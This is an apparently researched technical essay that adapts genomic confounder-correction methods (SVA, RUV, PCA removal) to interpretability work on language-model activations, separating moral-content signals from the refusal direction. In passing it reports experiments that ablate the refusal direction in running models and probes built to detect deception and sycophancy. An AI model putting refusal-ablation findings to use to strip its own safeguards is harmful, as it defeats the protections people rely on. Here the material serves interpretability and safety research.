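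An analyst who only wants a direction can ignore the shrinkage here, since (0, 1.5) and (0, 2) point the same way. With several target labels, cleaning only the activations also changes the directions. Suppose that two uncorrelated target labels each have a correlation of 0.5 with refusal, and that their true effects are β₁ and β₂. Cleaning only the activations then gives 0.75β₁ − 0.25β₂ as the effect of the first label, while the joint fit gives β₁. If β₁ and β₂ are equally long and at right angles, 0.75β₁ − 0.25β₂ has a cosine of 0.95 with β₁.

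The joint fit also estimates the refusal direction better. The difference in means between refused and answered prompts points along (3, 1), while the joint fit, which holds the moral label fixed, gives (3, 0). Subtracting Wα̂ from the activations then leaves every morally wrong prompt at (0, 2).

A higher correlation between the labels makes the joint estimate less precise. *Confounder Adjustment in Multiple Hypothesis Testing* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2015) derives the increase in variance, which for a single nuisance is a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²). This factor is 1.3 in the example, and 5.3 if the labels agree on 95% of prompts. If a model refuses all the morally wrong prompts and no others, SX is zero and the joint fit has no unique solution.

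Refusal is unusually well suited to this approach because the analyst can observe it. W can be a yes-or-no label for each reply, or a graded score such as the log odds of refusal that Arditi and colleagues used to filter prompts. The analyst needs W only for the prompts used in the fit. The fit accounts for refusal when estimating β̂, but it does not remove refusal from new activations. If β̂ is not orthogonal to α̂, its dot product with a new activation will still change when the model refuses, so the analyst also has to remove the component along α̂ from the vector used for scoring.

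### When nobody has recorded the nuisance

Topic, tone and persona are harder to label than refusal, and a model's tendency to refuse may not show in its output. In these cases W is unknown, and the data alone can't determine β.

Regressing the activations on the target label alone gives, apart from noise,

τ = β + δα

where δ is how much the nuisance increases with the target label. In the eight-prompt example, this is (1.5, 2) = (0, 2) + 0.5 × (3, 0). The analyst can learn about α from the variation that remains after regressing out the target label. But if the activations have p coordinates, τ provides p numbers from which to find the p entries of β and also δ. Any part of β that lies along α could equally be due to the nuisance.

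Wang and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, it is enough either to know in advance that the target has no effect on certain genes, called negative controls, or to assume that it affects fewer than about half of the genes.

Suppose an unrecorded batch shifts each of five genes by 2, so α = (2, 2, 2, 2, 2). The measured effects of disease are τ = (1, 1, 1, 1, 4). If disease has no effect on the first gene, the 1 measured there must come from the batch, so δ = 0.5 and β = (0, 0, 0, 0, 3). Assuming instead that disease affects few genes gives the same answer, because δ = 0.5 makes four effects zero and no other value makes more than one zero. Without either assumption, the batch could be unrelated to the disease, in which case δ = 0 and β = (1, 1, 1, 1, 4).

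### Surrogate variable analysis

Surrogate variable analysis (SVA) relies on there being enough genes that the artefact affects and the trait doesn't, and it searches for those genes in the data. Leek adapted it to sequencing counts as svaseq, which works roughly as follows:

1. Transform each count g to log(g + 1), so that a few very active genes don't dominate.
2. For each gene, estimate the probability that unrecorded artefacts affect it and the trait doesn't.
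3. Weight the genes by these probabilities and find the leading components of the weighted data. Each component assigns one number to every sample, and these numbers are the surrogate variables.
4. Repeat the second and third steps with the updated estimates.
5. Regress every gene on the trait and the surrogate variables together.

Leek explains that the regression needs only the artefacts' combined contribution to each gene. The surrogate variables can therefore be any set that spans the same space as the artefacts, and don't have to match them one by one.

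The search for unaffected genes is less reliable when the artefact correlates with the trait. Wang and colleagues point out that a gene can show little association with the trait because a real effect and the artefact cancel out. In the five-gene example, a gene with a true effect of −1 would have a measured effect of −1 + 0.5 × 2 = 0 and would seem suitable for estimating the batch. An early version of SVA selected genes by this kind of weak association. The later version updates its weights repeatedly but isn't guaranteed to converge.

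The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. Leek combined two gene-expression studies, treated the study as an artificial batch and looked for differences between men and women. He then resampled the data so that study and sex were moderately correlated (r² = 0.33). Correcting with svaseq gave results closer to those from adjusting for the true batch than did the versions of removal of unwanted variation (RUV) that took their controls from the data. One of those versions first regressed out sex and then estimated the batch from the residuals. It did worse than no correction because regressing out sex had also removed part of the batch signal.

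Wang and colleagues simulated 5,000 genes, of which about 5% had real effects, with hidden factors that explained half the variance of the trait. SVA produced far too many false positives. It ranked genes better than an uncorrected analysis, but much worse than methods based on known controls or an explicit sparsity assumption. *Multiple hypothesis testing adjusted for latent variables* (2013) introduced a sparsity-based method called LEAPP and compared it with SVA. The two methods performed almost equally well when the hidden factor was unrelated to the trait. When the factor and the trait were correlated, LEAPP was second only to a method given the hidden factor.

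These results are compatible. Leek compared how methods ranked genes, and also found that methods without known controls gave incorrect significance levels when batch and trait were correlated. SVA is therefore a reasonable choice when a hidden nuisance is at most modestly linked to the target. It is a less reasonable choice for refusal, which tends to be strongly linked to moral content.

### Negative-control genes

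RUV methods estimate the nuisance from genes that the analyst believes the target does not affect. Housekeeping genes, which perform basic functions in every cell, are a common choice. Laboratories can also add known quantities of artificial RNA to each sample. This RNA reveals technical artefacts but not biological nuisances such as ancestry.

Gagnon-Bartsch and Speed introduced a two-step method, RUV-2, in 2012:

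1. Take only the columns of Y for the control genes. The target has no effect on them, so they contain just the nuisance and noise. The sample scores on their leading components give an estimate Ŵ.
2. Regress every gene on X and Ŵ together.

A later version, RUV-4, first regresses out the target label and estimates α from what remains. It then uses the control genes to find δ, as in the five-gene example. Gerard and Stephens give the conditions under which the two versions are equivalent. They also combine both versions in a general framework that treats the nuisance contributions to the non-control genes as missing entries of a matrix to be filled in.

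Gerard and Stephens also show that such a correction can still be needed after randomisation. They split 20 tissue samples at random into two groups of 10, so any difference between the groups was due to chance. A valid test would have given p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1 across genes. In three separate random splits, the p-values were far from even, because a hidden factor that happened to differ between the groups shifted many genes at once. A chance gap in refusal rates between two groups of prompts would likewise affect every coordinate that refusal contributes to.

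Known controls helped a great deal in the simulations by Wang and colleagues. With only 30 control genes out of 5,000, their RUV-style method kept false positives at the intended rate, though it lost some statistical power. Versions that ignored uncertainty in the estimated nuisance produced too many false positives.

Analysts often accept imperfect controls. *Removing unwanted variation from large-scale RNA sequencing data with PRPS* describes choosing candidate control genes from the literature or the data and keeping them if the correction improves various quality measures. This flexibility is useful, but the result then depends on the chosen measures.

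A joint fit isn't always better than cleaning first. In *PCA outperforms popular hidden variable inference methods for molecular QTL mapping*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2022) tested methods for linking genetic variants to gene activity. One of these, PEER, produces both estimated nuisance factors and a cleaned dataset. Including the factors in the regression worked better than using the cleaned data when they gave PEER the true number of factors, but worse when they gave it too many.

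In the same study, plain PCA outperformed SVA and PEER, although it did poorly in Leek's simulations. The difference probably depends on how many genes the target affects. A single genetic variant usually affects few genes and hardly influences the leading components, whereas a trait that affects many genes can become part of them.

### Neutral text provides control samples

Neither assumption carries over well to activations, because the residual stream's axes are arbitrary. An analyst can't expect any coordinate to serve as a negative control, and whether the target affects only a few coordinates depends on the axes as well as the target. The effect (0, 0, 0, 0, 3) in the five-gene example involves one gene, but the same vector can have five nonzero entries if the axes are rotated. The sparsity assumption may be more plausible for the features found by a sparse autoencoder, a network trained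 to describe each activation using a few features from a large set, although one concept may still be spread over several features.

Neutral transcripts, like those Sofroniew and colleagues used to clean their emotion vectors, are control samples, meaning rows of Y in which the target is absent, whereas control genes are columns that the target does not affect. Control genes are used to estimate W, the amount of the nuisance in each sample, and control samples are used to estimate α, the effect of the nuisance on each coordinate.

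Jacob, Gagnon-Bartsch and Speed (2015), in *Correcting gene expression data*, develop a method based on control samples. They take the same tissue measured twice, for example in different laboratories, and subtract one measurement from the other. The biology cancels, so the difference contains only nuisance and noise. Then they:

1. find the leading components of these differences, which give an estimate α̂;
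2. regress the control genes of each sample on the corresponding entries of α̂, which gives Ŵ;
3. subtract Ŵα̂ from all the data.

The second step still needs control genes. If the analyst has none and uses every column instead, Ŵ = Yα̂ᵀ(α̂α̂ᵀ)⁻¹, and the corrected data are

Y − Ŵα̂ = Y(I − α̂ᵀ(α̂α̂ᵀ)⁻¹α̂)

Projecting the neutral components out of activations is an orthogonal projection, equivalent to a control-sample correction that treats every coordinate as a negative control. It leaves the target direction intact only if that direction is orthogonal to the nuisance directions. The joint regression doesn't require this, because it separates the two signals using prompts on which the target and nuisance labels differ.

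Jacob and colleagues compared several corrections on simulated data with 100 samples, 10,000 genes and 100 control genes, plus 10 samples measured twice. None of the corrections used the target labels. The table shows the squared error in the corrected data as a fraction of the size of the true clean data.

| Correction | Target and nuisance nearly unrelated | Strongly related | Identical |
|---|---|---|---|
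| None | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Estimate W from control genes, then clean Y | 0.17 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| Alternate between estimating target and nuisance | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| Repeated samples | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Alternating between the signals is a way to fit them jointly when the target is unknown, and here it also included a penalty on the size of the correction. In all three cases its error was well below that of cleaning Y once, although it rose to 0.40 when the target and nuisance were identical. Using repeated samples worked equally well in every case because the target cancels within each pair, however strongly it is related to the nuisance elsewhere.

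Using the 9,900 affected genes as controls in the repeated-sample method reduced its error slightly, from 0.32 to 0.28 in the first column. However, the simulation drew the target and nuisance effects independently, which favours projection. In 10,000 dimensions, independent directions have a typical cosine of about 0.01, so projection removes almost none of the target. With about 15 effective dimensions, as at OLMo-3's decision token, the typical cosine would be about 0.26, so projection would remove more of it.

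The repeated samples also have to differ in the nuisance. *How data analysis affects power, reproducibility and biological insight of RNA-seq studies* notes that this kind of correction removes only the unwanted variation observed among replicates. If a laboratory processes all the treated samples in one batch and all the untreated ones in another, the replicates within each group don't show how the batches differ. Similarly, neutral transcripts in which the assistant always helps don't show how refusal changes the activations.

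Wang, Miehling and colleagues paired a refusing reply with an agreeing reply to the same question. These pairs are the closest match to a repeated sample, since moral content should largely cancel within each pair. If written refusals resemble the model's own, an analyst could use such pairs to estimate α and then look for moral content in other prompts.

### Balancing, matching and stratifying prompts

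An analyst who can choose the prompts may not need a regression. If the morally wrong and harmless groups have the same refusal rate, ρ is zero and the plain difference in means equals the joint estimate, up to the coding of the labels. In the eight-prompt example, keeping one prompt of each kind gives a difference of (0, 4), which lies along the true target direction. This discards half the data, but weighting the prompts instead would keep all of it.

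Stratifying uses all the prompts. The analyst splits them by whether the model refused or answered, computes the difference in mean activation between morally wrong and harmless prompts within each group, and averages the two differences. In the example, both differences are (0, 4).

The joint fit also averages these two differences, but it weights each group of n prompts in proportion to n·q(1 − q), where q is the fraction that are morally wrong. Suppose the model refused 100 prompts, 90 of them morally wrong, and answered 100, half of them morally wrong. The weights are 100 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 9 and 100 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 25, so the difference among answered prompts counts almost three times as much. This weighting is efficient when the target has the same effect in both groups, because the difference among refused prompts depends on only 10 prompts that are not morally wrong.

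The joint model assumes that the target has the same effect in both groups, and stratifying lets the analyst check this. A low cosine between the two differences, after allowing for noise, would mean that moral wrongness is represented differently in activations that lead to a refusal. An average would then be misleading, and the analyst should report both directions. Reblitz-Richardson's moral-judgement direction effectively uses only the answered group, since the model gave a verdict in both conditions.

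All of these designs hold refusal fixed, so they share the collider problem, in which two unrelated causes of refusal become correlated among the refused prompts. They also need enough prompts on which the labels disagree. If the model refuses nearly everything in the morally wrong group, weighting cannot make up for the missing answers.

Matching on the activations themselves is a less demanding alternative. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) pairs each activation from a "positive" set of texts with its nearest neighbour by cosine similarity in a "negative" set, and subtracts one from the other. The subtraction is meant to cancel what the two activations share, such as information about the current word. In the eight-prompt example, this method pairs each morally wrong prompt with a harmless one that has the same refusal status, so every difference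 is (0, 4). With real activations, the nearest neighbour may match in topic but differ in refusal status. The same negative example can also appear in many pairs, which gives its peculiarities extra weight.

### Estimating several directions together

Hiramatsu and colleagues then train a small sparse autoencoder on the matched differences. It reconstructs each difference as a weighted sum of a few learned vectors, with no negative weights. This models the target and the nuisance jointly without labels for either, and it assumes sparsity in the concepts in each difference rather than in the coordinates.

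The researchers tested the method on medical texts and on safe and unsafe replies, using two models. Adding the resulting vectors to a model's activations had consistent and distinguishable effects. The process still depends on judgement, because other language models interpret the vectors and vote on which to keep. A vector they label "refusal" may also contain some of the target, and the reconstruction does not prevent this.

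*PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) divides activations into two parts and keeps both. The paper builds 200 pairs of multiple-choice prompts. Every prompt states which option the user prefers and ends with the answer "(A)". In the sycophantic version, option A is the user's choice, and in the honest version it is the answer the model gives when nobody states an opinion. The two versions therefore cannot be distinguished by their final tokens.

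The researchers subtracted one activation from the other in each pair, ran PCA on the differences, and kept 100 or 150 components depending on the model. They then multiplied the part of an activation inside this subspace by β² and the rest by β, where β is a strength setting. Raising β made three models more honest almost steadily across three datasets, with an average rank correlation of 0.92 between β and the effect. Among variants that removed or changed part of the method, the best reached 0.48, so discarding part of the activation or scaling both parts alike made control less predictable.

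This is good evidence for keeping both parts when controlling behaviour, but weaker evidence that the subspace isolates sycophancy. Chen and colleagues centred the differences before running PCA, so the subspace describes how the sycophantic–honest difference varies between questions and may leave out the average difference. They also make no claim about the mechanism behind the effect.

### Cluster normalisation

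Cluster normalisation, which Laurito and colleagues proposed in 2024, resembles stratifying but needs no nuisance labels. It was designed for contrast-consistent search and similar methods, which compare a "yes" and a "no" version of each question:

1. Average the activations of the two versions of each question.
2. Group the questions by clustering these averages.
3. Within each cluster, standardise the "yes" activations to have mean zero and unit variance, and do the same for the "no" activations.
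4. Subtract the "no" activation from the "yes" activation for each question and fit an unsupervised probe to the results.

The average of a pair is the same whichever version is true, so the clusters should reflect features such as topic and style rather than the answers to the questions. The original procedure standardises across the whole dataset, which leaves a difference between, for example, prompts containing "banana" and those containing "shed". Standardising within each cluster removes that difference if the clusters separate the prompts by those words.

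Laurito and colleagues tested this with Mistral-7B on film reviews, adding one of two random words to each prompt. Average accuracy rose from 0.53 to 0.77 for contrast-consistent search and from 0.51 to 0.81 for a probe based on the first principal component. A probe trained with the correct labels reached 0.94. The researchers used cluster normalisation only for training and standardised the test data as a whole, so the probes had to work on ordinary activations.

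Across six models, cluster normalisation helped most clearly on prompts with the distracting words, where the distractor was strong enough to form clusters. It did no obvious harm in the experiment where Alice's attitude to companies failed to mislead the probes, since both kinds of normalisation gave high accuracy there. In later tests by Canavan and colleagues, it did not solve the problem of salient distractors, which suggests that the improvement doesn't extend to more realistic distractors.

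Refusal may not form suitable clusters either. Maskey and colleagues found strong grouping by task, so clustering would probably separate translation from sentiment analysis and leave refused and answered prompts mixed. Since refusals are easy to observe, an analyst can group the prompts directly by whether the model refused them.

### Keeping the dominant signal as a coordinate

Some researchers use a strong signal as the basis for detection instead of removing it. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (Mahadik and Skapars, 2026) does this with persona. A probe trained on one deception dataset often fails on another because it has learned features peculiar to the first, such as its format. Mahadik and Skapars reasoned that probes for deception and sycophancy might generalise better if they treated these behaviours as properties of the character a model is playing.

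For deception, Mahadik and Skapars instructed Llama 3.2-3B to play eight deceptive characters, such as a "spin doctor", seven honest ones, such as a "fact checker", and a default assistant. Each character had two versions of its instructions and answered 10 questions about what to disclose. For sycophancy, they used five flattering characters, five critical ones and the default, with 12 questions. They averaged the layer-14 activations over each character's replies, subtracted the mean across characters and ran PCA. In both cases, the first component cleanly separated the harmful characters from the harmless ones.

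They then reduced each activation from the test datasets to its scores on the first three persona components and trained logistic-regression probes on those scores. Each behaviour had five datasets, with 84 to 599 training examples and 22 to 201 test examples. They trained a probe on each dataset and tested it on all five, which gives 20 tests per behaviour on a dataset the probe wasn't trained on.

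The persona-based probes did better than probes on raw activations in most of these transfer tests, especially where the raw probes had transferred poorly. Some did worse when trained and tested on the same dataset, where features peculiar to that dataset are useful. The sycophancy datasets formed two groups. Raw probes worked well within each group but transferred badly between them, and the persona components improved this transfer. Combining 13 harmful and 12 harmless characters into one set of components also helped many probes transfer between deception and sycophancy.

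Part of the explanation is that a probe with three weights can't fit the many accidental features that a probe with thousands of weights can fit from a few hundred examples. Mahadik and Skapars also compared persona components with random subspaces and with the datasets' own principal components, which are the right controls for this effect. The gains may be somewhat overstated, because the researchers explored several families of deceptive characters before choosing one. They used only two models, and the components for the larger one, Llama 3-8B, came from characters played by the smaller one.

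The experiment doesn't show that persona should stay in every analysis. The chosen characters differed mainly in honesty or flattery, so the leading component was close to the target by design, unlike an axis from a varied cast such as Lu and colleagues' 275 roles. A strong signal is useful for detection if its link with the target also holds where the detector will be used. One of the five deception datasets consists of role-play and another includes instructions to deceive, so persona and deception were probably linked in much of the test data too. Persona coordinates could entirely miss deception by a model that is still playing its usual helpful assistant.

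## Overcorrection: losing the target along with the nuisance

All of these methods can remove part of the target signal along with the nuisance. Geneticists call this overcorrection and tolerate some of it because removing a large nuisance can reveal far more signal than it destroys.

### Gains and losses from removing components

Fehrmann, Jansen and colleagues (2011), in *Trans-eQTLs Reveal That Independent Genetic Variants Associated with a Complex Phenotype Converge*, searched blood samples from 1,469 people for genetic variants associated with gene activity. Some variants lie close to the gene they affect, while others lie far away, often on another chromosome, and usually have weaker effects. The researchers ran PCA on the gene-activity data and removed up to 100 leading components, five at a time, because they expected these components to reflect mostly batches, health and environment.

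Removing 25 components raised the number of distant associations from 82 to a peak of 244, and 62 of the original 82 (76%) were still detectable. Removing 50 components doubled the number of nearby associations, and 4,965 of the original 5,950 (83.5%) were still detectable.

The gain comes from lower noise. Suppose a variant explains 1% of the variance in a gene's activity and the nuisance components explain 60%. Removing the components raises the variant's share of the remaining variance to 2.5%. With 1,469 people, the estimated effect rises from 3.8 standard errors above zero to 6.1. The search for distant associations involved 13 billion tests, so an effect had to be about 5.9 standard errors above zero to be significant.

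Some of the losses were probably real associations. The researchers had set the expected share of false positives at 5%, or about 4 of the original 82 distant associations and 300 of the 5,950 nearby ones. The correction lost 20 distant associations and 985 nearby ones. Fehrmann and colleagues suggest that many of the lost nearby associations were false positives, because all had been weak, but false positives at the intended rate would account for fewer than a third of them. Others may have fallen just below the threshold by chance.

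Distant associations are especially vulnerable because a variant that affects many genes can become a component itself. Fehrmann and colleagues checked for this by testing whether genetic variants influenced the components. In the larger of their two datasets, variants influenced 3 of the first 25 components and 11 of the next 25. Removing the second 25 would therefore have destroyed much more of the target, which is consistent with the peak at 25.

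Qin, Elston and Zhu (2011), in *Interrogating population structure and its impact on association tests*, took the correction much further. They analysed a simulated trait in 697 people from seven populations, so they knew which nine genes influenced it. Their components, derived from the genotypes, captured ancestry.

| Adjustment, in addition to age, sex and smoking | True genes found | False genes found |
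|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 65 |
| Reported population | 2 | 57 |
| 10 components | 2 | 6 |
| 15 components | 2 | 5 |
| 100 components | 2 | 1 |
| 200 components | 0 | 0 |

Removing the first 10 components eliminated 59 false findings without losing any true ones. Increasing the number removed from 100 to 200 eliminated the last false gene and both true genes. With 697 people, removing any 200 components would remove about 29% of the variation in an unrelated variable, and the leading genotype components remove more than that from a typical gene. These figures come from one run of the simulation, so the exact number of components at which the true genes disappear is uncertain.

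One safeguard is to adjust only for components that aren't associated with the target. Pierce, Tong and colleagues (2014), in *Mediation Analysis Demonstrates That Trans-eQTLs Are Often Explained by Cis-Mediation*, adjusted for 80 components when they tested for associations between genetic variants and the expression of nearby genes in 1,799 Bangladeshi adults. For distant genes, they adjusted only for the 14 of these components that had no significant association with any variant. This left the other 66 in the data, including any nuisance variation they contained.

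An analyst could apply the same rule to activation components estimated from neutral text, keeping any that correlate with the target label. The rule is less useful for refusal, which usually correlates with moral content and so would nearly always be kept.

### Signals the analyst did not name

Surrogate variable analysis (SVA) protects only the effects that an analyst names in the statistical model. Jaffe, Hyde and colleagues (2015), in *Practical impacts of genomic data “cleaning” on biological discovery*, examined the consequences in human stem cells grown towards two fates. They named only the growth treatment in the model, and SVA estimated 27 surrogate variables.

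The correction worked well for the named effect. Before the correction, the second principal component followed the date the laboratory scanned each sample. Afterwards, the first two components both followed the treatment. The gene OLFML1, which had not passed the significance threshold (p = 8 × 10⁻⁵), now differed clearly between the two fates (p = 4 × 10⁻²⁹).

The same correction removed the difference between the sexes. The gene RPS4Y1 is on the Y chromosome, so only male cells express it, and in the raw data its activity was more than 256 times higher in male cell lines. In the cleaned data this difference disappeared entirely. SVA had treated sex as an artefact because it affects many genes. The correction also removed the effect of how many copies of the gene GSTT1 each cell line carried. Both effects survived when the researchers specified sex and GSTT1 copy number in the model.

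Cleaning also hid individual exceptions. Several cell lines had failed to switch on PAX6, a gene that normally becomes active in one of the two fates, but the cleaned data no longer showed this. The equivalent in a language model would be a few prompts on which it behaves differently from usual, which may be the ones a safety researcher most wants to find.

Naming the target may not protect it if the model represents it in the wrong form. Jaffe and colleagues also analysed 269 brain samples from people of all ages, including fetuses. The activity of one gene, CNDP1, changed mainly between birth and age 10. When they set SVA to preserve a flexible curve for age, this pattern survived. With two simpler curves, the change appeared spread over the first 50 years of life in the cleaned data. A yes-or-no label for moral wrongness could distort a graded moral signal in a similar way.

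Jaffe and colleagues conclude that cleaned data are unsuitable for open exploration and that each new question requires cleaning the original data again. The same applies to activations. If an analyst cleans them while protecting honesty, they may no longer contain information about sycophancy or persona. SPLICE has the same limitation because it protects only the target it is given.

### Measuring overcorrection

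Detecting overcorrection requires a signal already known to be real. *Batch correction evaluation framework using a-priori gene-gene associations* (Somekh, Shen-Orr and Kohane, 2019) uses gene pairs from an outside database built on thousands of experiments, some very likely to be associated and others probably unrelated. It compares five corrections on six human tissues. A good correction should preserve the correlations between associated genes and bring those between unrelated genes close to zero.

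Removing hidden factors with PCA or PEER pushed correlations towards zero for both associated and unrelated gene pairs. In fat tissue, two genes from the insulin-signalling pathway had a correlation of 0.534 after adjustment for known confounders, but about zero after removal of principal components. Overall, adjusting for known confounders distinguished associated pairs from unrelated ones better than removing hidden factors did. The outside database could itself contain artefacts shared by many experiments, which would make lighter corrections look better than they are. Even so, the result suggests that an analyst who has refusal labels should use them before trying unlabelled components.

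Researchers who study single cells have developed more direct tests. They often combine measurements of individual cells from many batches, and an aggressive correction can also merge different cell types. *Learning interpretable cellular and gene signature embeddings from single-cell transcriptomic data* (2021) tests for this by taking pancreas data from five batches and deleting the insulin-producing beta cells from all but one. A method that overcorrects will force the batches to match by grouping the remaining beta cells with another cell type.

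Recent benchmarks show that overcorrection is still common. *Batch correction methods used in single-cell RNA sequencing analyses* (Antonsson and Melsted, 2025) measured how much eight widely used methods changed both the distances between cells and the clusters the cells formed. Three methods, MNN, SCVI and LIGER, often altered the data considerably. Another four, including ComBat and Seurat, introduced smaller but detectable artefacts.

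*scCobra allows contrastive cell embedding learning with domain adaptation* (2025) reports an overcorrection score for ordinary and perturbed versions of one type of immune cell. Higher scores mean a greater risk of overcorrection.

| Method | Overcorrection score |
|---|---|
| Seurat, Harmony, scDREAMER | above 0.35 |
| scDML | 0.278 |
| scVI | 0.158 |
| scCobra | 0.038 |
| Scanorama | 0.0 |

Scanorama's perfect score is misleading because the method left cells of the same type separated by batch. A method that did nothing could also score well, so the score is useful only alongside a measure of how much nuisance remains. The ranking also comes from scCobra's developers, who were evaluating their own method. It puts scVI well ahead of Seurat, whereas Antonsson and Melsted found that scVI altered the data more, so the ranking depends on the test.

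The 2026 results point to a trade-off between mixing batches and preserving biological differences. *scDecorr* introduces a method that mixes batches less thoroughly to keep rare cell types and those found in only one batch. The method scored best for preserving biological differences in its developers' tests. *SCMBench*, which compares ten methods on six simulated datasets with varying batch effects, also finds that stronger batch correction tends to remove biological signal.

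An equivalent test for activations would use a dataset in which one moral category, such as cruelty to animals, appears only among refused prompts. If the correction makes that category harder to tell from others, it has removed some of the target.

### How much of a target direction survives

If the target and refusal directions have a cosine of 0.6, projecting out the refusal direction leaves 64% of the target's squared length. Each further direction perpendicular to those already removed takes away a share of the original squared length equal to its squared cosine with the target, so a second refusal direction with a cosine of 0.4 would reduce the remainder to 48%.

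Removing the overlap between the nuisance direction and the estimated target direction is overcorrection only if the overlap is part of the target itself, and not if it comes from unequal refusal rates in the prompts used to estimate the target direction.

Removing a nuisance direction can help even when it also removes some of the target signal. Suppose the target shifts activations by 1 unit and noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. Refusal adds fluctuations along its own direction that are unrelated to the target. The table shows how many standard deviations of the score separate the groups with and without the target when the cosine between the target and refusal directions is 0.6.

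| Size of refusal's fluctuations | Score on the target direction, nothing removed | Score after projection | Best possible linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| 1.25 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

Projection helps the simple score only if refusal's fluctuations are more than 1.25 times the noise. On ordinary prompts, which provoke few refusals, projection could easily make the score worse. With enough data, a fitted probe does at least as well as projection in every row, because it can give the refusal direction less weight without discarding it.

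### Moral judgement after the removal of refusal

Reblitz-Richardson tested for overcorrection in running models by removing the refusal direction and giving each model 48 scenarios that required a moral verdict.

| Model | Accuracy before removal | Accuracy after removal |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.75 | 0.73 (0.79 in a second run) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.875 | 0.812 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.75 | 0.604 |

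OLMo-3 answered 36 scenarios correctly before the removal and 35 or 38 after it, so its judgement was almost unchanged. A further test on OLMo-3, which used 120 questions and removed the direction at only one layer, also detected no effect beyond that of random directions, although it could have missed a change of up to about 13 percentage points. Qwen gave three fewer correct answers after the removal, which was within the range for random directions.

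Removing the refusal direction cut Llama's correct answers from 36 to 29, a loss of 15 percentage points with a 95% interval of 6 to 25. The loss grew with the strength of the removal, and at half strength accuracy fell by 8 points while the refusal rate stayed the same. Removing random directions of the same size left accuracy at 0.747 on average, with a spread of 0.007, and removing a persona direction left it at 0.75. The damage therefore seems specific to the refusal direction, but its size is uncertain because the test was small.

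Reblitz-Richardson explains this by proposing that refusal in Llama draws on broad moral content, so the refusal direction contains some of it. The evidence comes from swapping moral content between matched requests at layer 12. In Llama, swapping only the moral subspace reproduced 0.85 of the full swap's effect on refusal and 0.79 of its effect on judgement. Swapping the harm direction alone reproduced 0.59 of the effect on refusal. The explanation also fits the early fall in judgement, which would be hard to explain if judgement depended on the act of refusing.

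Two common checks would not have revealed the problem in Llama. The cosine between the refusal and moral-judgement directions was slightly lower in Llama than in OLMo-3, and linear probes for moral content were 100% accurate in all three models before and after the removal. A probe can remain 100% accurate after losing part of its signal, and information that it still detects may no longer reach the computations that produce a verdict.

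### When refusal carries a value's effect

Removing the refusal direction can also delete part of the target even when the two directions don't overlap. This happens when refusal is a mediator, for example when a cruel request leads a model to refuse, and refusing makes its reply curt.

Suppose that representing a request as cruel raises a model's probability of refusing by 0.8, and that refusing makes its reply 5 units curter. Cruelty also makes the reply 1 unit curter directly. The total effect of cruelty is

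1 + 0.8 × 5 = 5 units

Removing refusal's contribution leaves only the direct effect of 1 unit and discards 80% of the value's influence on the reply. That is correct if the analyst is asking whether cruelty affects tone apart from refusal, but it badly understates how much the model's values shape what it writes. An analyst who wants the value itself can look for it earlier, in the tokens of the request or in layers before the model has computed a refusal.

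Pierce and colleagues studied mediation between genes, in which a variant alters the activity of a nearby gene, which then alters the activity of a distant one. Of the distant associations they found, 189 involved a variant also associated with a nearby gene. Adjusting for the nearby gene's activity significantly weakened 39 of them. An analyst who treated that activity as a nuisance would have removed real genetic effects.

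Simulations by Pierce and colleagues also show why mediation is easy to underestimate. Even when a variant's whole effect passed through the nearby gene, adjusting for that gene removed only part of the association if its measurement was noisy. They therefore caution that mediation may be complete even when it looks partial. Similarly, if the refusal direction is imprecise, projecting it out may weaken a value signal only slightly even when the signal acts mainly through refusal.

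*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (June 2026) provides direct evidence that persona affects behaviour through refusal. In experiments on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, shifting the models towards a compliant persona made them refuse less. Cancelling the shift in certain later layers restored refusal, whereas projecting out a random direction there did not. The pattern across layers suggests that the models first computed a refusal and that persona then influenced whether they expressed it.

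The persona and refusal directions were nevertheless nearly orthogonal, with cosines of −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. Projecting out refusal would remove only 3% and 8% of the persona direction's squared length. Doing so could still hide much of the persona's effect on behaviour, because some of that effect is to change whether the model refuses. The experiment covers two fairly small models and one persona. That persona is partly defined by a willingness to answer without caveats, so it may be more closely linked to refusal than other character traits are.

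### Orthogonal directions can still interact

Projecting out a direction leaves scores on orthogonal directions unchanged, but only in the layer where the projection is applied. Suppose an activation is (1, 1), where the first coordinate is refusal and the second is the target. If the next layer adds half of the first coordinate to the second, the target's score becomes 1.5. If the analyst removes refusal before that layer runs, the score stays at 1.

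Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, observed this kind of interaction in real models. They took the standard refusal direction and an orthogonal direction that also influenced refusal, and found that removing either one from a running model changed how strongly the other appeared in later layers. They call two directions representationally independent only if removing either one leaves the activations' cosine with the other unchanged at every layer examined. This condition is stricter than orthogonality, but they found directions that nearly met it.

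Both directions in this experiment were related to refusal, so they may interact more than refusal and honesty would. Still, the result means that a low cosine is not enough to show that an intervention on refusal will leave a value direction unaffected. An analyst who intervenes on a running model should also measure the target's score in later layers, with and without the removal, and compare any change with the effect of removing random directions of the same size.

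## Confounded adjustment: when the correction creates a false signal

Overcorrection weakens a real signal, but a correction can also create a false one, which is harder to notice because it looks like a finding. This confounded adjustment arises when the correction variable is entangled with the target, as refusal usually is with moral content. Geneticists have traced several ways this happens. Researchers have tested little of this on activations, so the consequences for refusal are mostly inferred from the algebra.

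### Cleaned data that look too certain

Many geneticists split the joint regression into two steps. They fit the model and subtract only the estimated batch effects, then compare the groups as if there had been no batches. The subtraction doesn't change the estimated group difference. However, Nygaard, Rødland and Hovig (2015) show in *Methods that remove batch effects while retaining group differences* that the later comparison understates its margin of error.

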